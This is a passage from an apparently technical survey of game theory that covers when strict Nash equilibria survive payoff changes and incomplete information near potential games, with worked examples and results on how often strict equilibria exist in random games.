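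*State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* shows that the same bound holds for games between large populations: if all payoffs change by less than η, a strict equilibrium whose smallest payoff gap is Δ keeps a gap of more than Δ − 2η. The bound requires a finite number of strategies. When strategies vary continuously, a player can lose arbitrarily little by deviating, and Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust equilibria in continuous games* that an arbitrarily small change in the payoff functions can upset any equilibrium.

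### An example with two equilibria

Two players each choose A or B. Each receives 2 at (A, A), 1 at (B, B) and 0 otherwise. The common payoff is an exact potential. The equilibria (A, A) and (B, B) have margins 2 and 1, the amounts a player loses by deviating alone.

Now add a harmonic part that raises the deviator's gain by c on each step of the cycle (A, A) → (A, B) → (B, B) → (B, A) → (A, A). This is matching pennies with stakes of c/2:

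| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 + c/2, 2 − c/2 | −c/2, c/2 |
| **B** | −c/2, c/2 | 1 + c/2, 1 − c/2 |

The gains around the cycle were −2, 1, −1 and 2, and are now c − 2, c + 1, c − 1 and c + 2. The new gains sum to 4c, so the game's distance from the nearest exact potential game is c, and the original game is one of the exact potential games at that distance.

The column player gains c − 2 by leaving (A, A) and c − 1 by leaving (B, B). The row player loses more than before by leaving either. The margins are therefore 2 − c and 1 − c for as long as these numbers are positive, exactly the m − d of the test. Here are the payoffs for three values of c, with the unique best replies in bold:

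| Profile | c = 0.5 | c = 1.5 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | **2.25**, **1.75** | **2.75**, **1.25** | **3.25**, 0.75 |
| (A, B) | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.75, 0.75 | −1.25, **1.25** |
| (B, A) | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.75, **0.75** | −1.25, **1.25** |
| (B, B) | **1.25**, **0.75** | **1.75**, 0.25 | **2.25**, −0.25 |

At c = 1 the column player is indifferent at (B, B), and between c = 1 and c = 2 only (A, A) is an equilibrium. At c = 2 the column player is indifferent at (A, A). Above c = 2 every step of the cycle raises the moving player's payoff, so the only equilibrium is mixed. At c = 2.5, for instance, the row player chooses A with probability 3/4 and the column player with probability 7/16.

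In this game the equilibrium with the higher potential survives larger changes in payoffs, but this isn't always true. In an example from Arditti and colleagues, seven players in a network each choose one of two options and want to differ from their neighbours. The potential reaches its maximum of 6 at an equilibrium where one player is indifferent between the options, so an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can break it. Another equilibrium has a potential of only 4, but any player who switches loses at least 2, so it survives if every payoff changes by less than 1.

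### Games close to a potential game

The margin test implies that a game has a strict equilibrium if its distance from some exact potential game is less than that potential game's largest margin.

To apply this to a payoff table, one can proceed as follows.

1. Solve the linear program of the previous section for a nearest potential game. This gives a potential φ and a distance d.
2. For each profile, find the smallest drop in φ to a neighbour, which is the margin in the potential game if it is positive.
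3. If the drop exceeds d at some profile, that profile is a strict equilibrium of the original game, with margin at least the difference.

The nearest potential game isn't always the best one to use. In the main example of the previous section, (B, B) has margin 4, but the nearest potential game given there has distance 2 and a margin of only 2 at (B, B), so the test narrowly fails. If we instead set φ = 10 at (B, B) and 0 elsewhere, deviations from (B, B) lose 4 and 8 in the original game and 10 each in the new one. The gains on the other two edges are 6 and 0 in the original game and 0 in the new one. The distance is therefore 6 and the new game's margin at (B, B) is 10, so the test guarantees a margin of 4, which is the true margin in the original game.

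The test can recover the exact margin m of any strict equilibrium s. Let M be the largest gain or loss from any deviation in the game, and set φ = M + m at s and 0 elsewhere. The distance is then M and the margin in the potential game is M + m, so the test gives exactly m. A game therefore has a strict equilibrium if and only if its distance to some exact potential game is smaller than that potential game's largest margin. But we need to know s to build this potential game, so the equivalence doesn't help us find a strict equilibrium.

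Marking the best replies is quicker for a single table, but the test is more useful when one calculation has to cover many games. In the driving game where road Y costs 2.5, for example, the three strict equilibria have margin 0.5. If each driver's true costs differ from this model by at most 0.2, the gain from switching roads changes by at most 0.4, which is less than the margin, so all three equilibria remain strict for any true costs in that range. This holds even if the true costs depend on who shares the road, in which case the game may have no potential.

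Arditti and colleagues also use the margin test to prove existence in games without a potential. The players in a network choose +1 or −1. Coordinators gain 1 for each neighbour who makes the same choice and lose 1 for each who doesn't, and for the other players it is the reverse. A coordinator linked to one of the others plays matching pennies with them, and if the network is connected and contains both types, the game never has an exact potential. It still has a pure equilibrium if every coordinator has at least as many neighbours among the coordinators as among the others:

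1. Let all coordinators choose +1. A coordinator with k coordinator neighbours would lose 2k by switching if the other players had no effect.
2. Each neighbour of the other type can reduce this loss by at most 2. With at most k such neighbours, the coordinator can't gain by switching, whatever they do.
3. With the coordinators' choices fixed, the game among the remaining players has an exact potential. At its maximum, none of them can gain by switching either.

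If each coordinator has more coordinator neighbours than neighbours of the other type, step 2 leaves a positive margin. Suppose three coordinators form a triangle and each has one neighbour of the other type. When all coordinators choose +1 and the rest choose −1, every player would lose 2 by switching, so the equilibrium is strict with margin 2.

### Where the test gives no answer

The margin test is sufficient but not necessary, because d covers every deviation in the game. If both payoffs at (B, B) in the A/B game rise from 1 to 101, two gains change by 100, but (A, A) is still strict with margin 2 because (B, B) isn't its neighbour. When we know both games in full, we need to compare only the deviations from s. The equilibrium stays strict exactly when each deviation's gain rises by less than that deviation originally lost.

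The test also fails if the potential game has no margin. Suppose two players always receive 0, and we add matching pennies with stakes of ε to their game. Each player's gain from switching actions changes by 2ε, and the new game has no pure equilibrium for any positive ε. So being close to a potential game, however close, does not by itself guarantee a pure equilibrium, let alone a strict one.

The same can happen in a game with real incentives. If road Y costs 2 instead of 2.5, six profiles tie for the highest potential. Suppose each driver likes sharing road X with one of the others and dislikes sharing it with the other. Driver 1 likes driver 3, driver 2 likes driver 1, and driver 3 likes driver 2. Sharing X with the liked driver adds ε to a driver's payoff, and sharing it with the disliked driver subtracts ε. If driver 1 is alone on X, driver 2 gains ε by joining. Driver 1 then gains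 ε by leaving, driver 3 gains ε by joining driver 2, and the moves cycle through all six profiles. At the other two profiles, where all three drivers take the same road, each driver gains 1 by switching. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, however small ε is. When Y costs 2.5, the three equilibria stay strict as long as ε is below 0.5.

A distance is small only relative to the margin, because multiplying every payoff by 1,000 multiplies both the distance and the margin by 1,000 but does not change the players' incentives.

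### A thin margin

Candogan and colleagues use the following game to show how much a small change can matter. The number θ is positive and close to zero:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, **1** | 0, 0 |
| **B** | **1**, 0 | **θ**, **2** |

The profile (B, B) is a strict equilibrium, but the row player would lose only θ by leaving it, so the margin is θ. Replacing θ with −θ changes one gain by 2θ, which is more than the margin. The row player now prefers A when the column player chooses B, and the game has no pure equilibrium. In its only equilibrium, the row player chooses A with probability 2/3 and the column player chooses A with probability θ/(1 + θ). A tiny change in the row player's payoff alone has therefore reduced the column player's expected payoff from 2 to 2/3.

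Before the payoffs changed, players who kept switching to better replies ended at (B, B). Now they cycle through all four profiles forever. The cycle includes (B, A), where the column player can gain 2 by switching, so the players repeatedly pass through a profile that is far from an equilibrium.

The original game in this example is far from any exact potential game, so the example isn't evidence that games near a potential game are fragile. The gains around its cycle are 1, 2, −θ and 1, which puts it at a distance of 1 − θ/4 from the nearest exact potential game. With θ = 0.01, this distance is about 100 times the margin. Three of the four steps in the cycle were already profitable, and the small change made the fourth profitable too.

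Candogan and colleagues point out that in a game without ties, sufficiently small changes leave every player's better replies the same. The changes are small enough if d is less than the smallest gain or loss from any deviation in the game. No arrow in the graph of deviations then changes direction, so all improvement paths and any ordinal potential survive along with the strict equilibria. In the A/B game, this condition holds for c below 1. In the game with θ, it requires d to be less than θ. No single limit on d works for all games without ties.

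### What remains when strict equilibria disappear

A profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating. By the bound in the previous section, every game at distance d from an exact potential game has a pure d-equilibrium, because any pure equilibrium of the potential game is one. This guarantee doesn't need a margin, unlike the one for a strict equilibrium. For example, all six tied profiles in the driving game with likes and dislikes are ε-equilibria.

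If that equilibrium has margin m in the potential game and d is larger than m, no deviation from it gains more than d − m, so a larger margin makes the approximation better. In the A/B game with c = 2.5, the column player can gain 0.5 by leaving (A, A) and 1.5 by leaving (B, B). The row player can gain 3.5 by leaving (A, B) and 4.5 by leaving (B, A).

Candogan and colleagues show that if no payoff differs by more than e between two games, every ε-equilibrium of one is an (ε + 2e)-equilibrium of the other.

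### Where better replies lead

An approximate equilibrium can exist without players ever reaching it. Candogan and colleagues study players who move one at a time. At each step one player is picked at random, and every player has a positive probability of being picked. If that player can gain by switching, they move to a randomly chosen better reply or, in another version of the process, to a best reply. Otherwise they stay put. Suppose the game has h profiles and is at distance d from an exact potential game. Then, with probability 1, the players visit only dh-equilibria after a finite number of steps.

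In the proof, the players eventually reach a set of profiles that they never leave and within which they can always return to any profile.

1. If this set contains only one profile, nobody can gain there, so it is a pure equilibrium.
2. Otherwise, let r be any profile in the set from which someone can gain, and let α be the largest possible gain from r. The players may make that move, and they can later return to r through further improving moves.
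3. After removing any detours, this closed path visits each profile at most once before it returns to r, so it has at most h moves. Its gains sum to at least α, because every other gain on it is positive.
4. In the potential game, the gains along the same path sum to zero. Each gain differs by at most d between the two games, so the sum in the original game is at most dh. Therefore α is at most dh.

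The bound is loose for most games because it allows for a cycle through every profile and counts all but one of the gains in that cycle as zero. Improvement cycles are often much shorter or don't exist. With ten players and two strategies each, the bound is 1,024d, which may be larger than any gain in the game.

In the A/B game the bound is 4c. It excludes both mismatched profiles only if c is below 0.4, but the players reach a pure equilibrium for every c up to 2. In the driving game with likes and dislikes, which has eight profiles, the bound is 8ε. The players end up cycling through the six tied profiles forever, but nobody can gain more than ε there. If ε = 0.01, the theorem correctly rules out the two profiles where all drivers take the same road, since each driver could gain 1 by switching roads.

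Still, no smaller multiple of d is correct for all games. Suppose that in a game with two players and two strategies each, the gains around the cycle are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 3.97. They sum to 4, so the distance from the nearest exact potential game is 1 and the bound is 4. The players cycle forever and keep returning to a profile where one of them can gain 3.97. The same construction, with a cycle through all the profiles, works for any number of players with two strategies each.

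Candogan and colleagues apply the theorem to the game between two colleagues who can work or shirk, which is at distance 1 from the game with this potential:

| | Work | Shirk at office | Shirk at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | 90 | −12 | 48 |
| **Shirk at office** | −12 | 0 | 24 |
| **Shirk at home** | 48 | 24 | 0 |

With nine profiles, the players must end among the 9-equilibria, the profiles where no player can gain more than 9 by switching alone. At every profile except (Work, Work), someone can gain at least 24, so the players must end there. Comparing the arrows gives the same result more directly. The smallest gain or loss in the potential game is 12, more than the distance of 1, so both games have the same improvement paths. The theorem is more useful when a change can reverse some arrows but leaves the large gains in place, as in the driving game.

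### Players who sometimes choose a worse reply

Candogan and colleagues also consider the logit response, where the player whose turn it is chooses each strategy with probability proportional to exp(u/τ). Here u is the strategy's payoff and τ > 0 determines how often players make mistakes. In an exact potential game, the long-run probability of each profile is proportional to exp(P/τ), so as τ approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time at the maximisers of P.

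In a game at distance d from an exact potential game, only profiles whose potential is within 4d(h − 1) of the maximum can keep a positive probability as τ goes to zero. In the A/B game, this rules out (B, B) if c is below 1/12. The bound is again cautious, because the players favour (A, A) whenever c is below 1. To leave (A, A), they need a mistake that lowers a player's payoff by at least 2 − c, but they can leave (B, B) after one that lowers it by only 1 − c. When c is between 1 and 2, (A, A) is the only equilibrium and the players still favour it.

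*On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) bounds the approximation error for a learning rule for mixed strategies in games with payoffs between −1 and 1. If the game is at distance d from a potential game, the rule keeps increasing a bounded potential function until no player can gain more than a constant times √d by changing strategy alone.

*Robustness of Dynamics in Games* (Arefizadeh, Etesami and colleagues, 2023) compares the players' updating rule with a contraction, a map that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed L < 1. If the rule never differs from the contraction by more than δ, each step multiplies the distance from the contraction's fixed point by at most L and then adds at most δ. The players therefore end up within about δ/(1 − L) of that point. The paper reports a tighter description of best-reply play near potential games than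 the dh bound gives. However, the method uses distances between strategies, so the strategies must be numbers, such as the quantities that firms produce.

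## Which strict equilibria survive uncertainty about payoffs

The margin test covers small payoff changes that every player knows about. A change can also be large but very unlikely, so that the players are almost sure it hasn't happened but can't be sure what the others know. This kind of uncertainty can remove a strict equilibrium, however large its margin.

### Robustness to incomplete information

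*The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) compares a finite game with nearby games that have the same players and strategies. In a nearby game, chance first draws a state with probabilities that all players know. Each player then learns something about the state, which is called the player's type. The nearby game is an ε-elaboration of the original if, with probability 1 − ε, all players have the same payoffs as in the original game and each player knows that their own payoffs are the same. In the remaining states, the payoffs can be anything.

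In an equilibrium of an ε-elaboration, every type plays a best reply given what it knows. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if, for every δ > 0, every ε-elaboration with small enough ε has an equilibrium in which the probability of each action profile is within δ of its original probability. A pure equilibrium is robust if every such elaboration has an equilibrium in which the players almost always play the original profile.

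A strict equilibrium can fail to survive only because payoffs in the unlikely states can differ freely from the originals. If they always differed by less than half the margin, the equilibrium would survive, because players could keep playing it in every state.

### How a strict equilibrium unravels

In the previous section's game, two players each receive 2 at (A, A), 1 at (B, B) and 0 otherwise. If the other player chooses A with probability q, A yields 2q and B yields 1 − q, so A is the best reply when q is above 1/3.

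Now suppose chance draws a number k from 0, 1, 2, … with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ. Player 1 learns only which of the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … contains k. Player 2 learns whether k is 0 and, if not, which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains it. Payoffs are the same as in the original game, except that A is a dominant strategy for player 2 when k is 0. Kajii and Morris use this information structure in a similar game.

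1. At 0, player 2 chooses A.
2. If player 1 learns that the number is 0 or 1, the probability of 0 is 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than 1/2. Player 2 chooses A at 0, so player 1 expects A with probability above 1/3 and chooses A too.
3. If player 2 learns that the number is 1 or 2, the probability of 1 is again 1/(2 − ε). Player 1 chooses A at 1, so player 2 chooses A.
4. The same reasoning applies to {2, 3}, then {3, 4}, and so on through all the types.

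In the only equilibrium, nobody chooses B, even though the payoffs are the original ones with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the average number is 99. With a number that high, both players know the payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on for dozens of levels, but the chain eventually reaches a type that is unsure.

B can't spread in the same way. A type chooses B only if it expects the other player to choose B with probability at least 2/3. At least two thirds of the type's probability must therefore lie in states where the other player already chooses B, which leaves at most one third for new states. Each step adds at most half as much probability as the one before, so a rare type that has probability ε and always chooses B can spread B to states with a total probability of at most ε(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2ε. With A, each step can add up to twice as much as the one before, so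 the spread need not stop.

Kajii and Morris turn this into a general theorem. A profile is p-dominant if each player i's strategy is a best reply whenever i expects the others to play their part with probability at least pᵢ. If the pᵢ sum to less than 1, the profile is robust, and every ε-elaboration has an equilibrium that plays it with probability at least

1 − ε(1 − minᵢ pᵢ)/(1 − Σᵢ pᵢ).

For (A, A), both pᵢ are 1/3, so the bound is 1 − 2ε. For (B, B), both are 2/3, so the theorem doesn't apply.

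Almost every game with two players and two strategies each has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has two strict equilibria, the robust one is the risk-dominant one, where the product of the two players' losses from deviating is larger. It need not have the larger margin. Suppose the row player gets 1 and the column player 10 at (A, A), both get 2 at (B, B), and both get 0 otherwise. The margin is 1 at (A, A) and 2 at (B, B), but the products are 10 and 4, so (A, A) is robust. If both players instead get 1 at both equilibria, the products are equal and neither equilibrium is robust. The chain above can then spread either strategy, because each is a best response when the opponent plays it with a probability of only 1/2.

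### Why the potential maximiser resists

The p-dominance condition becomes harder to meet with more players. Suppose three players each receive 2 if all choose A, 1 if all choose B, and 0 otherwise. Each pᵢ for A is still 1/3, but the three sum to 1, so the theorem no longer applies. The potential still selects the equilibrium where all choose A, because the players' common payoff is itself a potential and is highest there.

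Ui (1998) proves in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* that if an exact potential P has a unique maximiser, that profile is robust to canonical elaborations, the ε-elaborations in which every type with altered payoffs has a strictly dominant strategy. The proof uses the potential as the basic existence proof does, but averages it over the states.

1. Let the altered types play their dominant strategies, and let V be the expected value of P over all states.
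2. When any other type switches strategy, its player's expected payoff changes by exactly as much as V. Strategies for these types that maximise V therefore form an equilibrium.
3. Let P₁, P₂ and P₀ be the highest, second-highest and lowest values of P. If all unaltered types played their part of the maximiser, V would be at least (1 − ε)P₁ + εP₀. The equilibrium in step 2 must do at least as well.
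4. If that equilibrium plays the maximiser with probability π, V is at most πP₁ + (1 − π)P₂. Combining the two bounds gives π ≥ 1 − ε(P₁ − P₀)/(P₁ − P₂).

In the game with payoffs 2, 1 and 0, the bound is 1 − 2ε regardless of the number of players. With ε = 0.01, the probability that all players choose A is at least 0.98 in some equilibrium.

One of Ui's own examples shows that two players can be enough for p-dominance to fail. The players share these payoffs:

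| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **c** | 2 | 0 | 3 |

All three diagonal profiles are strict equilibria, and each has p₁ + p₂ > 1. For (a, a), p₁ and p₂ are both at least 3/5. The potential selects (a, a), with the bound 1 − 4ε.

Maximising the potential proves that a pure equilibrium exists, but every other strict local maximum is also a strict equilibrium. Ui's theorem shows that the global maximiser survives uncertainty about payoffs, but leaves open whether the others do. In the game with payoffs 2, 1 and 0, the contagion argument rules out (B, B).

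The selected equilibrium can be worse for every player than another strict equilibrium, as in the earlier coordination game where each player loses 100 whenever the other chooses A. That loss doesn't depend on the player's own choice, so it doesn't affect which equilibrium is robust.

### Generalised potentials

Morris and Ui (2002), in *Generalized Potentials and Robust Sets of Equilibria*, prove one theorem that covers both p-dominance and potentials. They use a function F that assigns a number to each combination of strategy sets, one set per player. Suppose a player has beliefs about which sets the others will choose from, and picks the set that maximises the expected value of F, or the largest such set if several tie. F is a generalised potential if the chosen set always contains a best reply, however the others choose within their sets.

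In one of their examples, which has no exact potential, two players each choose 0, 1 or 2. If both choose 2, each receives 1, and if only one does, both receive 0. If neither chooses 2, they play a version of matching pennies in which the winner receives 3 and the loser 2. The row player wins if their choices match, and the column player wins if they differ.

The only pure equilibrium is (2, 2), which is strict with margin 1. Let F be 2 if both players' sets are {0, 1}, 1 if both are {0, 1, 2}, and 0 if they differ. If a player thinks the other's set is {0, 1} with probability above 1/3, the expected value of F is higher for {0, 1} than for {0, 1, 2}. Strategies 0 and 1 then earn more than 5/6 on average, while 2 earns less than 2/3, so 0 or 1 is a best reply.

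A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over profiles such that, if a mediator draws a profile from it and privately tells each player their part, nobody gains by disobeying. Morris and Ui prove that if F has a unique maximiser, the correlated equilibria inside it form a robust set, meaning that every nearby game has an equilibrium close to one of them. In this game, the only correlated equilibrium inside {0, 1} × {0, 1} is the mixed equilibrium in which both players choose 0 and 1 with equal probability, so it is robust. The strict equilibrium isn't, because a player wants to choose 2 only if the other does so with probability at least 5/7. A rare type committed to 0 or 1 therefore starts a chain of eliminations that rules out 2 for every type.

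For a p-dominant profile whose pᵢ sum to less than 1, Morris and Ui build a suitable function directly. Its value is 1 − Σpᵢ at that profile. At any other profile, its value is the negative of the sum of pᵢ over the players who choose their action in the p-dominant profile. In the first game of this section, the function equals 1/3 at (A, A), 0 at (B, B) and −1/3 at the other two profiles. Multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 gives the ordinary potential.

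### Which nearby games the theorems cover

Kajii and Morris allow altered types to have any payoffs, including payoffs that make their best reply depend on what others do. Ui's proof can't hold such types fixed in step 1. If F is also defined for each player's full set of strategies, Morris and Ui avoid this problem by assigning the full set to altered types. Their theorem also covers all elaborations if the game has a monotone potential and either the game or the potential is supermodular. On each side of a monotone potential's maximiser, the potential's best replies must be at least as far from the maximiser as the game's own. An exact potential with a unique maximiser meets this condition once the strategies have an order, so in the three-player game above, everyone choosing A is robust to all elaborations.

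Pram (2019) proves in *On the equivalence of robustness to canonical and general elaborations* that robustness to canonical elaborations is equivalent to robustness to all elaborations if a mediator can privately advise each type in the nearby games. Together with Ui's theorem, this implies that a unique potential maximiser is robust to all elaborations when there is such a mediator. Without the mediator, the two kinds of robustness differ, a result that Morris and Ui (2025) report in *Incomplete Information Robustness* and credit to Satoru Takahashi.

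| Result | Condition on the original game | Nearby games covered |
|---|---|---|
| Kajii and Morris | Only one correlated equilibrium | All elaborations |
| Kajii and Morris | A p-dominant profile with Σpᵢ < 1 | All elaborations |
| Ui | An exact potential with a unique maximiser | Canonical elaborations |
| Morris and Ui | A weighted potential with a unique maximiser | Canonical elaborations |
| Morris and Ui | A generalised potential with a unique maximiser | Canonical elaborations, or all if F covers each player's full set |
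| Morris and Ui | A monotone potential, with it or the game supermodular | All elaborations |
| Ui with Pram | An exact potential with a unique maximiser | All elaborations, if a mediator can advise the types |

The first row includes every dominance-solvable game, so the strict equilibria that remain after removing strictly dominated strategies are always robust.

### Games with no robust equilibrium

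A game's only equilibrium can be strict and still not robust. In an example from Kajii and Morris, three players each choose Heads, Tails or Safe. Player 1 wants to differ from player 3, player 2 from player 1, and player 3 from player 2. Safe always yields 1/4. Heads and Tails yield 1 if the player one wants to differ from chooses the opposite side, −1 if that player chooses the same side, and 0 if that player chooses Safe. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses Safe, and the margin is 1/4.

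In the nearby game, chance again draws a number, and almost all types learn only that it is one of three consecutive numbers. Heads is a dominant strategy for player 3 at 0 and 1. When player 1 learns that the number is 0, 1 or 2, the probability of 0 or 1 is at least 2/3, so Tails yields at least 1/3 and beats Safe. At {1, 2, 3}, player 2 then expects Tails with probability at least 2/3 and chooses Heads. The reasoning continues in this way through all the numbers, so nobody chooses Safe.

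Every choice in this chain beats the next-best option by at least 1/12, so small changes to the payoffs don't restore a robust equilibrium, and there is an open set of games without one. The example is consistent with Ui's theorem because the game has no exact potential, or even an ordinal one. This is because players 1, 2 and 3 can switch in turn from (Heads, Tails, Heads), gaining 2 each time, and return to the start after six moves.

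An ordinal potential isn't enough to select a robust equilibrium. In one game, three players have two strategies each. They receive 6, 1 and 1 if all choose the first strategy, 2 each if all choose the second, and 0 otherwise. A function equal to 1 at the two strict equilibria and 0 elsewhere is an ordinal potential. But Morris and Ui show that neither this game nor any sufficiently similar one has a local potential with its maximum at either equilibrium. With two strategies per player, a local potential is essentially a monotone potential. In their 2025 paper, they report that Oyama and Takahashi proved that a monotone potential is necessary for robustness in supermodular games with two strategies per player. So in almost all games close to this one, neither strict equilibrium is robust.

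### How the selection depends on the information allowed

The main objection to this kind of selection is that it depends on which information structures count as nearby. Kajii and Morris prove that every strict equilibrium is robust if the players' types are independent or the number of states can't exceed a fixed limit. With independent types, player 1 always assigns probability at most ε to player 2's rare type, so the contagion stops at its first step.

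Limiting the number of states protects B less than it seems to. If each number is slightly less than twice as likely as the one before, seven numbers are enough for A to replace B everywhere when ε = 0.01, and twenty are enough when ε is one in a million. But with seven numbers and ε = 0.001, A can spread only to numbers whose combined probability is at most about 13%. Kajii and Morris argue that anyone who limits the number of states should also stop requiring the result to hold for arbitrarily small ε.

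The selection also depends on all players assigning the same probabilities to the states before they learn anything. Suppose chance draws a number from 1 to 2N, but player 1 considers odd numbers far more likely than even ones, and player 2 the reverse. Player 1 learns which of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains the number. Player 2 learns the number exactly if it is 1 or 2N, and otherwise learns which of the pairs {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … contains it. Each type that learns a pair is then almost certain that the lower number occurred. If B is dominant for player 2 at 1, every type of both players ends up playing B instead of the potential's maximiser, (A, A), even though neither player gives the number 1 a probability above 1/N.

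Every strict equilibrium survives under a stricter definition of "nearby", a result Kajii and Morris credit to Monderer and Samet. The definition requires a high probability that all players believe with probability at least p that the payoffs are the original ones, that all believe with probability at least p that everyone believes this, and so on without end. The value of p must be close enough to 1, and for (B, B), 2/3 is enough. Someone applying the theorems therefore has to judge whether the players share this near-certainty, for example because of a public announcement, or only have accurate private information.

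Some evidence suggests that the selection isn't specific to these chains of numbers. Kajii and Morris point out that Carlsson and van Damme also obtained the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player games with two strategies each, using noisy continuous signals of the payoffs.

If the original game contains uncertainty, the outcome that maximises the expected potential may be one that independent choices can't produce. In an example from Morris and Ui, two players each receive 1 if their actions match in the first state or differ in the second, and 0 otherwise. The states are equally likely and neither player learns anything about them, so every profile yields 1/2 on average. But in a nearby game, a chain of types makes the players match in the first state and differ in the second almost all the time. No equilibrium with independent choices is therefore robust in this example, even if it maximises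 the expected potential among such equilibria. However, if the potential game is supermodular and a single equilibrium maximises the expected potential, that equilibrium is robust.

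## How often strict equilibria exist in random and economic games

One way to see how common strict equilibria are is to draw the payoffs at random and calculate how often a game has one.

### Independent payoffs

Suppose every payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, so every pure equilibrium is strict. If player i has kᵢ strategies, i's strategy in a given profile is a best reply to the other players' strategies with probability 1/kᵢ. The players' payoffs are independent, so the profile is a strict equilibrium with probability 1/(k₁ × … × kₙ), which is 1/M in a game with M profiles. The expected number of strict equilibria is therefore M × 1/M = 1, whatever the size of the game.

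In a random game with two players and two strategies each, each player has a best reply to each of the opponent's two strategies. Each of these four best replies is independently equally likely to be either strategy, which gives 16 equally likely patterns. Two patterns are cycles with no strict equilibrium, two have strict equilibria in opposite corners of the payoff table, and the other twelve have exactly one. A strict equilibrium therefore exists with probability 14/16 = 7/8.

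For two players with m strategies each, strict equilibria can't share a row or a column. There are C(m, k)² k! ways to place k of them, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. All k profiles in one placement are equilibria with probability 1/m²ᵏ. By inclusion and exclusion, the probability that the game has no strict equilibrium is

Σₖ (−1)ᵏ C(m, k)² k! / m²ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to m.

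As m grows, each term approaches (−1)ᵏ/k! and the sum approaches 1/e. The probability that a strict equilibrium exists is 87.5% for m = 2, 78.6% for m = 3 and 67.2% for m = 10, and it tends to 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%.

Scarsini and Rinott (2000), in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*, study what happens as the number of either players or strategies grows. When payoffs are independent, the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so the probability that a game has none approaches 1/e. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, prove this limit as the number of players grows, with a fixed upper bound on the number of strategies per player. They find the same limit when each player's payoff depends only on their neighbours in a network, provided the network is well enough connected.

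If the number of strategies grows instead, the same limit holds only if it grows for at least two players, as Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) note in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*. With two rows and very many columns, for example, the column player's best replies to the two rows almost certainly differ. Each gives an equilibrium with probability 1/2, so the probability that at least one exists tends to 3/4.

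### Related payoffs

A random potential for an m by m game assigns each profile an independent random value. A profile is a strict equilibrium if its value is the highest of the 2m − 1 values in its row and column, which has probability 1/(2m − 1). The expected number of strict equilibria is m²/(2m − 1), or about 5.3 for m = 10, and there is always at least one. With n players and two strategies each, the expected number is 2ⁿ/(n + 1), or about 93 for ten players.

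Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, collect the results for five kinds of two-player game. In each, the row player's payoffs are independent draws and the column player's follow from the stated relation:

| Column player's payoffs | Expected number of strict equilibria | For m = 10 | Limit of the probability that one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
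| Independent draws | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| The same after exchanging roles (symmetric game) | 2 − 1/m | 1.9 | 78% |
| The negative after exchanging roles | 1 − 1/m | 0.9 | 63% |
| The negative at the same profile (zero-sum game) | (m!)²/(2m − 1)! | 0.0001 | 0% |
| The same at the same profile | m²/(2m − 1) | 5.3 | 100% |

Symmetric games have more equilibria than games with independent payoffs. At each of the m profiles where both players choose the same strategy, a best reply for one player is also a best reply for the other, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/m instead of 1/m². In a zero-sum game, the row player's payoff at an equilibrium must be the highest in its column and the lowest in its row, so an equilibrium becomes very unlikely as the table grows.

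Even a weak relation between payoffs can have a large effect. Mimun and colleagues let the two players' payoffs at each profile coincide with probability p and be independent otherwise. The expected number of equilibria is then

p × m²/(2m − 1) + (1 − p).

With p = 0.1, this is 1.4 for m = 10 and 50.9 for m = 1,000. For any fixed positive p, the probability that a strict equilibrium exists tends to 1 as m grows.

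Pradelski and Tarbush show a similar effect with many players. At each profile, player i's payoff is an independent draw vᵢ plus λ times the average of all players' draws. For any fixed λ > 0, the probability that a strict equilibrium exists tends to 1 as the number of players grows. With λ = 1 and 100 players, the correlation between any two players' payoffs is only about 0.03. But at an equilibrium most players' own draws are above average, which raises the shared term and makes deviating less attractive for everyone.

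### Thin margins and ties

Random games with many players have strict equilibria about as often as large two-player ones, but with small margins. Suppose n players have two strategies each and all payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1. A player loses at least δ by deviating from a given profile with probability (1 − δ)²/2. The expected number of strict equilibria with a margin of at least δ is therefore

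2ⁿ × [(1 − δ)²/2]ⁿ = (1 − δ)²ⁿ.

The margin averages 1/(2n + 1) over all equilibria of all such games, or about 0.05 for ten players and 0.005 for 100. By the margin test, an equilibrium with a margin of 0.005 is certain to survive only if every payoff changes by less than 0.0025.

Coarse payoffs can therefore remove most strict equilibria. Let α be the probability that two independent payoffs tie. With two strategies each, a given strategy is strictly better than the other with probability (1 − α)/2 and at least as good with probability (1 + α)/2. The expected number of strict equilibria is (1 − α)ⁿ, and the expected number of pure equilibria is (1 + α)ⁿ. If payoffs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, then α = 0.1:

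| Players | Expected pure equilibria | Expected strict equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 0.00003 |

*Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) studies this model and also finds that the two kinds of equilibrium behave very differently when ties have positive probability. Pradelski and Tarbush show that if the number of possible payoff values grows faster than the number of players, the limit is 63%, as without ties. If it grows more slowly, a pure equilibrium almost certainly exists but, by the formula (1 − α)ⁿ, a strict one almost certainly doesn't.

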